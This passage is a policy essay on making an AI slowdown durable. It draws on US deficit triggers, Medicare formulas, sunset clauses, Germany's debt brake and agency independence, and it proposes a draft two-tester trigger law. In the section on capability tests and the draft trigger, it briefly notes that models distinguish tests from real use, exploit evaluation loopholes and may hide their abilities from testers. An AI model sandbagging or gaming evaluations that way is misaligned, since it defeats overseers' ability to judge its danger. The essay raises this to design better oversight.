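- **Fixed funding.** The Federal Reserve has a budget that Congress doesn't control, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting head, a Trump appointee, declined to ask for the next instalment. Fixed funding protects an agency from Congress and not from its own leader.
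- **Duties enforceable in court.** A law can say that the agency must act by a certain date and let outsiders sue if it does not. This can be slow. In 2007 the Supreme Court told the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider whether greenhouse gases endanger the public, and the agency gave its answer in December 2009, under a new president.
- **State regulators.** A president can't dismiss officials in California or New York. Congress can override state law, however, so this protection lasts only as long as Congress allows.
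- **Published reasons.** A duty to publish every exemption, with the evidence for it, gives courts and journalists something to examine. It doesn't stop a government that is willing to be criticised.
- **Outside auditors.** A president can't dismiss the employees of a private auditing firm. But if the government decides which firms may audit, it can license lenient ones, and if Congress gives the auditors power to punish companies, the argument in *Slaughter* may reach them too.

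These protections are weak separately, but together they can deter an override. Suppose an override requires ministers to publish an embarrassing explanation, defend a lawsuit and face tougher rules in two large states, and that each carries an immediate penalty of 0.6. The total penalty of 1.8 is more than the 1.6 they would gain, so the original slowdown survives. But that total is well short of the 5.6 that would match the long-run judgement, and if the lawsuit hurts ministers only a year later, it falls to about 1.56 and they override the slowdown.

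Enforcement is the largest remaining gap. In *Slaughter*, Roberts repeated that the executive branch decides how aggressively to pursue those who break the law. A president could leave the AI regulator, its budget and its rules untouched but bring no cases. Letting private citizens or states sue AI companies would help, if Congress could define who suffers a harm that courts recognise.

### What other constitutions allow

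The EU's treaties guarantee the independence of the European Central Bank, and changing them requires the agreement of every member state. EU law also requires each country to have an independent data protection authority. Hungary abolished its data protection commissioner's post at the end of 2011, before the commissioner's term was over, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this was unlawful. The commissioner did not get the job back, so the ruling was more useful as a warning to other governments than as a remedy.

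The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, has no such guarantee. It is part of the European Commission, which can reorganise it, although no single national government can.

Writing an agency into the constitution protects it only while no party or coalition can change the constitution alone. Mexico went further than most countries and gave its competition, telecoms and transparency regulators this protection. In December 2024 the governing coalition had enough votes to amend the constitution, and it abolished the regulators and moved their work into bodies under the executive.

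### The democratic objection

Roberts's argument in *Slaughter* is also the main democratic case against insulated agencies. When officials use power badly, he wrote, voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Gorsuch added that the officials presented as neutral experts often were not. William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, seems to have owed his job mainly to party loyalty, and had close ties to the lumber industry, which the FTC had investigated.

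Sotomayor replied that elected politicians had chosen this insulation and could abolish it. Voters who want faster AI development can still get it, but their representatives have to pass a law and defend it. Her argument is strongest soon after the legislature has debated the limit, and weakens as people who had no say replace the voters and legislators who supported the limit.

The NRC's experience also casts doubt on Roberts's claim that presidential control makes responsibility clear. Since the White House began reviewing the NRC's draft rules, outsiders no longer see what the agency originally proposed. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chair, told Camacho that the process had become less transparent. Voters can't blame a president for weakening a safety rule if they never learn what the regulator proposed. Congress could require an AI agency to publish its recommendation before the White House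 sees it, as the Climate Change Committee does with its advice to ministers. The president could still overrule the agency, but would have to do so publicly.

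## Writing automatic triggers into law

A president who can dismiss an agency's head can usually influence what the agency decides. A legislature can instead make the decision itself in advance with an automatic trigger, a legal provision that takes effect without a new vote once a stated condition is met. Since the 1980s the United States has used triggers to hold down its budget deficit and the cost of Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people. These laws have called for painful steps many times, and Congress has usually found a way to avoid them.

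### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has five parts. The examples in the table come from the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, known as Gramm–Rudman–Hollings.

| Part | In the 1985 deficit law |
|---|---|
| Measured condition | The forecast deficit is more than $10 billion above the year's limit (no margin in the first and last years) |
| Certifier | The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office |
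| Consequence | Cuts by a uniform percentage, half from defence and half from other programmes |
| Exceptions | Social Security and many other programmes are exempt, and Congress can suspend the limits in a war or recession |
| Vote needed to stop it | An ordinary law, which the president can veto |

A trigger works by changing what happens if nobody acts. In the running example, the slowdown costs 10 this year and the government values its benefit at 8.4, so the government would gain 1.6 by avoiding it. If the slowdown needs a new vote, the government can avoid it by doing nothing, but with a trigger it has to pass a law to stop the slowdown. It will do so only if passing that law costs it less than 1.6.

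An American law normally needs the support of the House, the president and 60 of the 100 senators. Suppose each of the three has a 70% chance of opposing the slowdown, independently of the others. The chance that all three would support starting it is then only 2.7%. If an existing law starts the slowdown automatically, stopping it requires all three to agree, which has a 34% chance, so the slowdown survives about two times in three.

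In practice they don't decide independently, because the same lobbyists and bad economic news reach all of them. American budget laws show how often they agree to escape the triggers.

### Deficit limits, 1985–1990

Gramm–Rudman–Hollings set yearly deficit limits that fell from $171.9 billion to zero in 1991, but it didn't specify how to meet them. Senator Phil Gramm later said that nobody had wanted the law's automatic cuts. The threat of cuts was meant to force a compromise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011).

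The certifier was the first part of the law to fail. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could not give the power to certify the cuts to the Comptroller General, an official whom only Congress could remove. The majority considered this an executive power because it required independent judgement about the forecasts. In September 1987 Congress gave the job to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), who works for the president. That fixed the constitutional problem, but presidents also benefit from a low deficit forecast.

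The 1987 law also raised the limits and postponed a balanced budget by two years.

| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 ($bn) | Limit set in 1987 ($bn) | Actual deficit ($bn) | Automatic cuts ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 | 11.7, carried out |
| 1987 | 144 | – | about 150 | None |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 | 20.0, cancelled after two months |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | about 153 | None |
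| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 220 | 16.1, reduced to about 4.6 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 | Over 80, cancelled |

The government exceeded the deficit limit every year, even in the two years without automatic cuts. This was possible because the cuts depended on a forecast made around the start of the fiscal year, in October, and the law required no later check of the actual deficit. For 1989, the forecast was $0.5 billion below the level that would have triggered cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*.

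Once the test had passed, Congress could spend freely for the rest of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Become Masters of Illusion When It Comes to Gramm-Rudman Law* (1989) describes how Congress put up to $20 billion of a bank bailout into the last weeks of fiscal 1989 and moved another $30 billion off the budget. The Pentagon moved a payday from 1 October to 29 September so that the wages would count in the earlier fiscal year. Senator Ernest Hollings, one of the law's sponsors, complained that colleagues were using the law as "a shield to hide behind".

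By autumn 1990, meeting the deficit limit would have required cutting defence by 34.7% and other covered programmes by 31.6%. President George H. W. Bush and Congress instead agreed on about $500 billion of savings over five years and replaced the deficit limits. This was arguably the compromise Gramm had wanted. But it took the threat of cuts that nobody could carry out, and it came about five weeks into the fiscal year in which the budget was supposed to balance under the original law.

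The replacement law worked better for a while. It capped the spending that Congress votes on each year and required legislators to offset new tax cuts and benefits. Whether these conditions were met depended on what Congress did, whereas the deficit also depended on the economy. From 1991 to 1999 the law triggered only two cuts, both tiny and accidental, but strong growth in the 1990s had made compliance easier. After the budget moved into surplus, Congress blocked two larger cuts in 2000 and erased the remaining balances in 2002.

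### Spending caps after 2011

The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped yearly spending for a decade and set up a committee of legislators to find at least $1.5 trillion in further savings. If the committee failed, automatic cuts of $1.2 trillion would follow, with much of that coming from defence so that both parties would want a deal. The committee failed anyway, and the cuts took effect on 1 March 2013, after Congress had postponed them from 2 January.

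Congress and the president raised the caps in four later deals, starting that December. The 2011 law had set the defence cap for 2019 at $616 billion, and the automatic cuts lowered it to $562 billion. A 2018 deal more than reversed those cuts, raising the cap to $647 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nearly $2 trillion of spending over the decade was also exempt from the caps, mostly because Congress labelled it war or emergency spending.

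The deals often allowed more spending now in exchange for cuts later, a trade that a present-biased government would find attractive every time. The 2013 deal raised the caps for the next two years and extended a separate set of automatic cuts in Medicare and other benefit programmes to 2023. Later laws extended those cuts to 2032, according to OMB (2025).

The law still achieved something. The Congressional Research Service's *Were the Discretionary Spending Caps Effective?* (2023) finds that spending was below the pre-law forecast in every year from 2012 to 2019. The 2% cut to Medicare payments is also still in force, after a pause during the pandemic. The cut is small and needs no yearly decision, and legislators can count each extension as a saving.

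### Pay-as-you-go since 2010

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 revived the rule that new tax cuts and benefits must not add to the deficit. The Office of Management and Budget keeps running totals of what new laws cost. If a total shows a net cost when a session of Congress ends, the president must order cuts in benefit programmes within 14 days.

No president has ever had to order the automatic spending cuts in the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act. Less than three weeks after the Act became law, Congress exempted about $9 billion of new spending by calling it an emergency. By the end of 2025, Congress had used 82 laws to keep $10.2 trillion off the ten-year scorecard and five more to erase another $6.8 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026).

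The latest wipe was the hardest to arrange. In July 2025 Republicans passed a large tax law through a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but restricts what a bill can contain. Wiping the total therefore took a separate bill and 60 votes. They got those votes in November by adding the wipe to the bill that ended a government shutdown, as The Center Square's *Congress used government funding bill to 'erase' $3.4 trillion in deficits* (2025) reported. This avoided cuts that could have reached $200 billion in the first year, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*.

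The 60-vote rule probably failed because the trigger's automatic cuts would have hit Medicare and other programmes that Democrats defend. If Democrats had insisted on the cuts, they would have harmed their own voters over a tax law that they had opposed and Republicans had passed.

### Medicare doctors' pay

In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that compared total Medicare spending on doctors with a target linked to economic growth. If spending exceeded the target, the formula cut every doctor's fees. This happened once, in 2002. From 2003 to April 2014 Congress passed 17 laws, some lasting only a month, to override further cuts.

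From 2007, when Congress overrode a cut, it usually wrote that later calculations should proceed as if the override had never happened, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*. The next cut therefore included all the earlier ones that Congress had skipped. The figures below come from *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR*, published by the American Medical Association, which lobbies for doctors.

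| Date | Scheduled cut | What doctors got instead |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | 5.0% | Freeze |
| January 2008 | 10.1% | 0.5% rise |
| July 2008 | 10.6% | Freeze, then 1.1% rise in 2009 |
| January 2010 | 21.2% | Freeze |
| January 2012 | 27.4% | Freeze |
| April 2015 | 21.2% | Freeze, and repeal of the formula |

Congress skipped a 5% cut in 2007, and the formula called for another 5.3% in 2008. Fees would have fallen to 0.95 × 0.947, or about 0.90 of their old level, which is roughly the 10.1% in the table. Congress then raised fees by 0.5% for six months, so returning to the same level would have taken a cut of 10.6%. More generally, if the formula calls for a cut of *s* each year and Congress freezes fees for *n* − 1 years, the next cut is

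$$1-(1-s)^n$$

With *s* at 5%, the cut grows to 14% in the third year and 23% in the fifth.

Congress built up this backlog because doing so lowered the official cost estimate for each override. Simply replacing the 2007 cut with a freeze would have cost an estimated $27 billion over ten years. Promising to make up the whole cut in 2008 reduced the estimate to about $3 billion.

The same arithmetic could ruin an AI trigger. Suppose overriding a slowdown costs the government 2. The slowdown in the running example survives because the government would gain only 1.6 by escaping it. Now suppose an emergency suspends the slowdown for a year, and the law then demands two years' worth at once, with a cost of 20 and a benefit of 28. The government values that benefit at only 16.8, so it would gain 3.2 by escaping. That is more than the 2 it costs to override the slowdown, so the government overrides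 it. After this one lapse, the trigger is too weak in every later year. A missed slowdown should therefore expire instead of being added to the next one.

It isn't clear that Congress was impatient about doctors' pay. The formula cut all doctors' fees when total spending rose, so a doctor gained nothing by ordering fewer tests, and many experts thought Congress should drop the formula. The threat of cuts may also have kept fees down, since doctors who faced a 20% cut were often relieved to get a freeze.

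### Two commissions

Congress has also set up commissions whose plans take effect unless it objects. One closed military bases, and another was supposed to control Medicare's costs.

For about a decade before 1988, the Pentagon closed no major base in the United States, because legislators could protect the ones in their own districts. Congress then gave the choice to a commission. Under the version it adopted in 1990, the Pentagon proposed a list, the commission revised it, and the president accepted or rejected the whole list. The closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days, and the president could veto that resolution. All five rounds from 1988 to 2005 took effect, closing more than 100 major bases. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking the list.

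The other commission was the Independent Payment Advisory Board, a Medicare board created in 2010 whose seats no president ever filled. If Medicare's costs per person were growing faster than a target, the board would propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress found equal savings elsewhere. If the board didn't act, the health secretary would have to propose the savings instead. Costs never grew fast enough to meet the trigger, and Congress repealed the board in a budget deal in February 2018.

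Both plans had a strong default, so the default can't explain why they turned out differently. Base closures badly hurt a few dozen districts. Legislators whose own bases were safe had no reason to help the losers, who couldn't trade votes to get a single base off the list. Medicare savings would have affected doctors, drug companies and patients in every district. Nobody knew in advance who would lose, so all of them had a reason to fight the board. Congress could also abolish the board without touching anything its supporters wanted.

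The Pentagon also wanted to close bases, whereas no part of the government wanted the blame for Medicare cuts. Even the base closure method lasted only as long as Congress kept authorizing it. From 2012, the Pentagon repeatedly asked for another round, and Congress refused.

The four questions used for central banks can be asked of these triggers too:

| Trigger | Did the costly moment come? | Did the government override? | By what route? | After how long? |
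|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit limits (1985) | Yes | Yes | Raised the limits, then replaced the law | 21 months to the first increase |
| Spending caps (2011) | Yes | Partly | Four budget deals and emergency labels | 17 months to the first delay |
| Pay-as-you-go (2010) | Yes | Yes | Exemptions and wiped totals | Under three weeks to the first emergency exemption |
| Doctors' pay (1997) | Yes | Yes | Temporary laws, then repeal | 13 months after the first cut |
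| Base closures (1988–2005) | Yes | No | None | Never overridden |
| Medicare board (2010) | No | Yes | Empty seats, then repeal | Nearly eight years to repeal |

### What an AI trigger could measure

A trigger for an AI slowdown could depend on how much computing power a company uses, what its models can do, or how much harm they have caused.

The EU's AI Act already has a compute trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption. None of this slows development directly, but a stricter law could use the same threshold to trigger a slowdown.

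A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a model trained with 3.7 × 10^23 calculations would match one that once needed 10^25, but a legal threshold of 10^25 would not cover it.

A threshold based on training compute also misses inference-time computing, the computing a model uses while answering. A company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 calculations, just under the threshold, and then let it spend 100 times as long on each hard problem. The model might solve many more of them, but its training total would be the same. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that gains increasingly come from this and other techniques applied after the initial training. They also found that larger training runs still help, so a compute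 threshold can still help identify models that deserve a closer look, but it is too crude to be the only trigger for slowing the industry.

Capability tests come closer to measuring what matters. But a tester who tries less hard will find less, and the company and perhaps the government would welcome that. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

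Counting incidents avoids that problem, since the harm has already happened, but counts of rare events vary a lot by chance. Suppose serious incidents average two a year and five in one year trigger a slowdown. Chance alone would trigger one in about 5% of years. If the true risk doubled to four a year, there would be no slowdown in 63% of years. The count would also rise as more people used AI, even if each use were as safe as before. Companies would also have a reason not to report incidents.

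The choice of measure also affects who can certify it. Under *Bowsher*, Congress can't give the job to its own audit office if the job requires judgement, and under *Slaughter* the president can dismiss most executive officials who might do it. Certifying a capability test requires a great deal of judgement, so the choice of certifier matters more than it does for a compute total, which requires little judgement but is the poorest measure of danger.

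A law can avoid this problem by keeping the limit in place until someone certifies that it is safe to lift, as California's ban on new nuclear plants does. A president who wanted to lift the limit then couldn't do so by leaving the certifier's post empty, but could still appoint someone who would certify anything.

### A draft trigger

A trigger that tries to avoid these problems might read as follows:

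> Two testers, one from the government and one from an outside laboratory, examine each new frontier model. If either finds that the model can complete a published list of AI research tasks without human help, or fails to report within 45 days, then for 90 days the company may not use the model to develop other models. Unless both testers confirm by the end of those 90 days that the model passes published safety tests, then for twelve months no large AI developer may start a training run bigger than its largest of the previous year. The president may suspend either limit once, for 30 days, by publicly naming an emergency. A suspension does not extend the limit. Congress may lift either limit only by a law that deals with nothing else.

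The first stage resembles the waiting period Amodei proposed. AI already helps build its successors, so the first stage would begin at once unless the task list went well beyond what present models can do.

**Moved targets.** The tasks need updating because companies may train their models on the published ones. But whoever updates them could also make them so hard that no model ever completes them. The law could let changes that make a slowdown easier to trigger apply immediately, and require a year's notice for changes that make it harder to trigger. A government then couldn't avoid this year's slowdown by changing the tasks. Congress could still change the notice rule itself, as it changed the deficit limits in 1987.

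The draft relies on test results, so nobody can avoid the trigger with an optimistic forecast. Because the limit is last year's largest run, developers also have less to gain from rushing through a bigger one at the last moment, a move like the Pentagon's early payday. Using two testers makes it less likely that a dangerous model is missed. If their errors are independent and each misses 30% of dangerous models, both miss only 9%. But if each wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, at least one tester flags 19% of them. A model that hides its abilities may well fool both testers, in which case the second adds little.

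**Emergency exceptions.** Congress made pay-as-you-go almost meaningless partly by calling ordinary spending an emergency, and Germany's debt brake has an emergency clause too. An AI trigger still needs an emergency exception, in case a rival's sudden advance makes the slowdown a mistake. A thirty-day exception would give Congress time to decide. A president might declare a second emergency anyway, and a court might not rule until most of the year had passed.

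**Consequences too harsh to be believed.** The draft has two stages because people doubt that a government will carry out very harsh consequences. Suppose the first stage costs 3 and brings a benefit of 6, and the second costs 7 and brings 8, for the usual total cost of 10 and benefit of 14. The government keeps the first stage without any commitment device, because it values the benefit at 3.6, more than the cost of 3. It would gain 2.2 by escaping the second stage, which costs 7 and brings a benefit it values at only 4.8. The table shows the country's net gain if the government faces one package or two separate stages.

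| Override cost | Net gain from a single package | Net gain from two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (overridden) | 3 (second stage overridden) |
| 2 | 4 | 3 (second stage overridden) |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

A single package does better than two stages only if the override cost is between 1.6 and 2.2. Two stages look safer because nobody can estimate that cost so closely, and Congress has so often escaped automatic triggers with little consequence.

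The stages also differ in who loses. The first would delay one company and benefit its rivals, so it resembles a base closure. The second would limit every large developer at once, giving them all a reason to lobby together, as the health industry did against the Medicare board. It would also punish careful companies for a careless one's model, and doctors made the same complaint about their formula.

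**Overrides in larger bills.** Congress rarely held a separate vote on escaping a trigger. It put overrides into defence budgets, payroll tax cuts and the bill that ended a shutdown, so legislators who wanted to keep the trigger would have had to vote against the whole bill. The draft's last sentence is meant to prevent this, but a later Congress could set that sentence aside in the same bill as the override. The Medicare board's law had a similar protection. Its fast-track procedure for abolishing the board could be used only in 2017 and required three-fifths of both houses. Congress let the deadline pass and repealed the board six months later with an ordinary law.

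## Setting expiry dates and making laws hard to repeal

Congress escaped most of its automatic triggers by passing another law. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the law's opponents only have to wait. Entrenchment instead makes a law harder to repeal, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote. Entrenchment can protect a law that slows AI down, and a sunset clause can also help if it applies to an exemption.

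### Expiring limits and expiring exemptions

Suppose the slowdown in the running example is a law that must be renewed every year. When renewal is due, the next costly year is about to start, so the government compares 10 with 8.4 and lets the law lapse. The override cost is zero on the expiry date, however high it was before.

Suppose that a permanent law limits the size of training runs but exempts companies for a year. If nobody acts, the exemption ends and the slowdown begins, as with an automatic trigger. The government renews the exemption only if renewal costs it less than 1.6.

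The default matters even when most politicians favour the slowdown. The earlier example with the House, the president and 60 senators gave each a 70% chance of opposing the slowdown. The table uses lower chances:

| Chance that each opposes the slowdown | Slowdown survives if it is permanent, or returns when an exemption expires | Slowdown survives if it needs renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 13% |
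| 20% | 99% | 51% |

In the last row, each of the three is 80% likely to support the slowdown, but a slowdown that needs renewal has about a 50% chance of continuing.

Congress has considered an expiring exemption for AI. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. State rules would have applied again after ten years, but by then companies would have built their businesses around the exemption. If such investment raised the cost of the slowdown from 10 to 12, the government's gain from renewing the exemption would rise from 1.6 to 3.6, so exemptions should be short.

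The date of the vote also matters. A government that had to decide a year before the slowdown expired whether to renew it would compare 6 with 8.4 and renew it. But Congress usually decides in the last days before a deadline, or just after it.

### Why legislatures pass temporary laws

In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) traces expiry dates back to the American colonies and gives two main reasons for using them. Temporary laws let legislators correct early mistakes, so Gersen recommends them for newly recognised risks, where the first attempt at a law is likely to be wrong. They also shift power from the president to Congress. In 1789 Elbridge Gerry argued that, without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block the repeal of a tax law.

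Gerry's argument is relevant to the veto problem that Justice Gorsuch described. If an AI regulator's powers expire, Congress can take them back by not renewing them. But if the slowdown depends on those powers to restrain companies, it ends when they expire. A drafter could avoid this by making the limit permanent and letting only the regulator's power to grant exemptions expire.

Expiry dates may also win votes, though the evidence is mixed. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) asked 1,639 American adults about proposed laws with and without sunset clauses. The clauses did not raise support overall, though they made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, with no matching effect among conservatives. In Israel's parliament, government bills with sunset clauses pass more often than government bills in general, according to *The Legisprudential and Political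 Functions of Temporary Legislation*. That may be because governments add the clauses to bills that are already urgent.

### What happened when laws came up for renewal

The US ban on assault weapons, a category of semi-automatic guns, began in 1994 with a ten-year term. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to a bill that would have protected gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby then turned against the bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. The ban lapsed that September, even though a majority of senators had voted to keep it and President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal.

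Tax cuts did much better. Republicans passed the cuts of 2001 and 2003 through the Senate's simple-majority procedure, which forbids adding to deficits beyond the period the budget covers, so the cuts had to expire. The Tax Policy Center estimated that letting them and some other tax breaks lapse would raise taxes for about 90% of Americans in 2013. The cuts expired on 31 December 2012, but two days later a new law restored most of them retroactively. It made 82% of the cuts, by value, permanent, and the rest were mainly cuts for people with high incomes, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Budget Deal Makes Permanent 82 Percent of President Bush’s Tax Cuts*.

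Underhill and Ayres note that in 2017 expiry dates reduced the official ten-year cost of another tax law from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Budget watchdogs predicted that Congress would renew the expiring tax cuts, and in July 2025 it made most of those for individuals permanent.

Surveillance powers have a more complicated record. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave investigators several new powers with expiry dates, including access to business records under the Patriot Act. It renewed them several times. In 2015 they lapsed briefly before Congress extended them for four years, according to the digital rights group EFF. They lapsed again in March 2020, and the two houses failed to agree on a renewal after President Trump threatened a veto.

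Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. According to NPR's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, the government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Congress had renewed the law since 2008, but for shorter and shorter periods, from more than five years in earlier renewals to two years in 2024 and six weeks in April 2026. The House failed to pass another short extension in June, and the law expired on June 12. The extension failed partly because Democrats distrusted Trump's choice of a loyalist to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

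The expiry did not stop the surveillance. A transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they run out, on 17 March 2027 according to Sledge. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) reports that two Republican committee chairs also asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that Congress had still not renewed the law by late November, and that supporters hoped to revive it through the yearly defence bill. The transition clause probably made it easier for legislators to let the law expire, because no intelligence would be lost for nine months.

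| Law | Who gained from renewal | Who gained from expiry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban | People who might otherwise have been shot, whom nobody could name | Gun makers and buyers | Lapsed after ten years |
| Tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 | Most households | Later taxpayers, who would inherit less debt | Mostly permanent |
| Individual tax cuts of 2017 | Most households | Later taxpayers | Mostly permanent |
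| Patriot Act powers | Investigators | People under surveillance, who rarely know it | Renewed several times, lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | Intelligence agencies | People whose messages the agencies collect | Renewed for 18 years, lapsed in 2026 |

An AI slowdown looks most like the assault weapons ban, because it would be easier to name the companies that would gain from the slowdown's expiry than the people it protected. Some bans have still lasted a long time despite needing yearly renewal, including American bans on offshore drilling and embryo editing.

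Famous cases may give a misleading picture of how often laws lapse. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary Israeli laws studied had expired. But many temporary laws probably deal with temporary problems, so nobody fights to renew them.

Agencies seem to survive their expiry dates more often. About half of the American states adopted sunset reviews for agencies from 1976 onwards. Texas has carried out 603 reviews of agencies and programmes since 1977, which led it to abolish 42 outright (7%) and merge or transfer another 54 (9%), according to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. An AI agency with an expiry date would therefore probably outlast a slowdown with one, especially if companies came to depend on the agency's licences.

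### Can one parliament bind the next?

In Britain, an ordinary Act can't prevent a later Parliament from repealing it. American courts have said much the same about Congress, so a clause requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal a law would probably not bind a later Congress. Protection against repeal normally has to go into a constitution.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule attacked this rule in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). They argued that legislatures already bind their successors in other ways, such as by borrowing money, and that nothing in the US Constitution forbids binding them by statute. They saw no constitutional reason why a legislature that may set its law to expire in five years may not also make the law hard to repeal.

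The law professors John C. Roberts (not the Chief Justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that each Congress has the same power to make and repeal laws. Entrenchment would let a majority keep governing after voters had removed it. A sunset clause doesn't raise this problem, because a later majority can pass the expired law again by the ordinary procedure. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport took a middle position in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003). They accepted entrenchment if passing the law took the same large majority as repealing it.

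### Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act

Before 2011, British prime ministers could call an election whenever it suited them. In 2010 the Conservatives formed a coalition with the much smaller Liberal Democrats, who feared that the prime minister, David Cameron, would call one as soon as the Conservatives could win alone. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 set elections five years apart. An early election required the votes of two-thirds of all MPs, or 434 out of 650, unless the government lost a confidence vote and no other government won one within 14 days.

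The coalition lasted its full five years. Cameron might have kept it together anyway, so this is weak evidence that the Act bound him. In 2017 Theresa May asked for an early election while far ahead in the polls, and MPs agreed by 522 to 13. Opposition parties could have blocked the election, but doing so would have made them look afraid of the voters.

The Act did hold back Boris Johnson. In September 2019 he wanted an election on 15 October, before Britain was due to leave the European Union on 31 October. He asked the Commons three times and never got more than 299 votes, well short of the two-thirds majority the Act required. Meanwhile, opposition MPs made sure that Britain would not leave without a deal on 31 October. Once the EU had agreed to a delay, most of them accepted an election, and on 29 October the Commons passed an essentially one-line bill setting the date as 12 December.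 As an ordinary bill it needed only a simple majority, though the 438 MPs who voted for it were enough to meet the two-thirds rule anyway.

Johnson couldn't use the one-line bill in September because he had no reliable majority, and opponents could have voted it down or changed the date. The Act therefore bound his government for eight weeks, but it would hardly have constrained one with a secure majority, which could have used the bill to avoid the two-thirds rule from the start. Parliament repealed the Act in March 2022 by ordinary law.

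### Germany's debt brake

Germany put a limit on borrowing into its constitution in 2009, with two-thirds majorities in both houses. This debt brake limits the federal deficit to 0.35% of GDP, adjusted for the state of the economy. In an emergency outside the government's control, a majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can suspend the limit, and a governing coalition usually has that majority.

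Germany's public debt fell from about 80% of GDP in 2010 to about 60% in 2019. Low interest rates and strong tax revenue made this fairly easy, so the fall is weak evidence of the debt brake's effect. The Bundestag suspended the limit in 2020 because of the pandemic, and again for 2021 and 2022.

The brake had its best test in November 2023, when the Federal Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The government declared another emergency for 2023, but for 2024 it kept to the limit, even though it wanted to borrow more. It ended subsidies for electric cars early and cut tax relief on farmers' diesel, despite large protests. A dispute over suspending the brake again helped break up the coalition in November 2024.

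Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats defended the brake in the February 2025 election but agreed to loosen it within weeks of winning. Parties that might block an amendment would have more than a third of the seats in the new Bundestag, so Merz's party and its partners put the amendment to the old Bundestag, which could still legally vote. It passed in March with about two dozen votes to spare. The amendment exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP from the brake, created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and let the states borrow a little.

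Germany had reasons besides impatience to borrow more. Doubts about American protection had made defence more urgent, and many economists thought the debt brake had kept the country from repairing its railways and bridges. If they were right, the brake blocked some borrowing that a patient government would have chosen.

| Case | Did the costly moment come? | Did the government override? | By what route? | After how long? |
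|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term Parliaments Act | Yes | Yes | One-line Act, then repeal | Just over eight years |
| Debt brake | Yes | Yes | Emergency clause, then amendment | Over ten years to the first suspension, nearly 16 to the 2025 amendment |

Germany's rule was much harder to escape than the US budget caps because, unlike the caps, it couldn't be set aside by an ordinary law and was enforced by a court.

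### Laws that create their own defenders

A law can also last because people would lose money if it ended. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation in 1978 survived partly because Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and airlines then built new routes and businesses around open competition. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes in return for lower rates, but it left the lobbies for those loopholes intact and created no strong group to oppose them. Congress later reopened many of the loopholes.

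Few groups would have a stake in defending an AI slowdown in its first year. Auditing firms would, because they would lose work if it ended, and so might companies slightly behind the leaders, which could lose the chance to catch up. Even the leading companies might have mixed feelings about the slowdown, since it would keep their existing models valuable for longer.

A government could give a limit on AI training stronger defenders by issuing tradable permits for large training runs. Companies that had bought permits would lose money if the limit ended. If their opposition reduced the government's support by 2, that loss would outweigh the 1.6 gained by escaping the slowdown. The price of a permit would also fall as soon as a president hinted at repeal, much as currency markets react when a government dismisses a central banker.

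But permit holders would have their own reasons to defend the limit, even if researchers found that the slowdown's benefit was only 9. They would want to exclude new companies whether or not that made AI safer.

### The democratic objection

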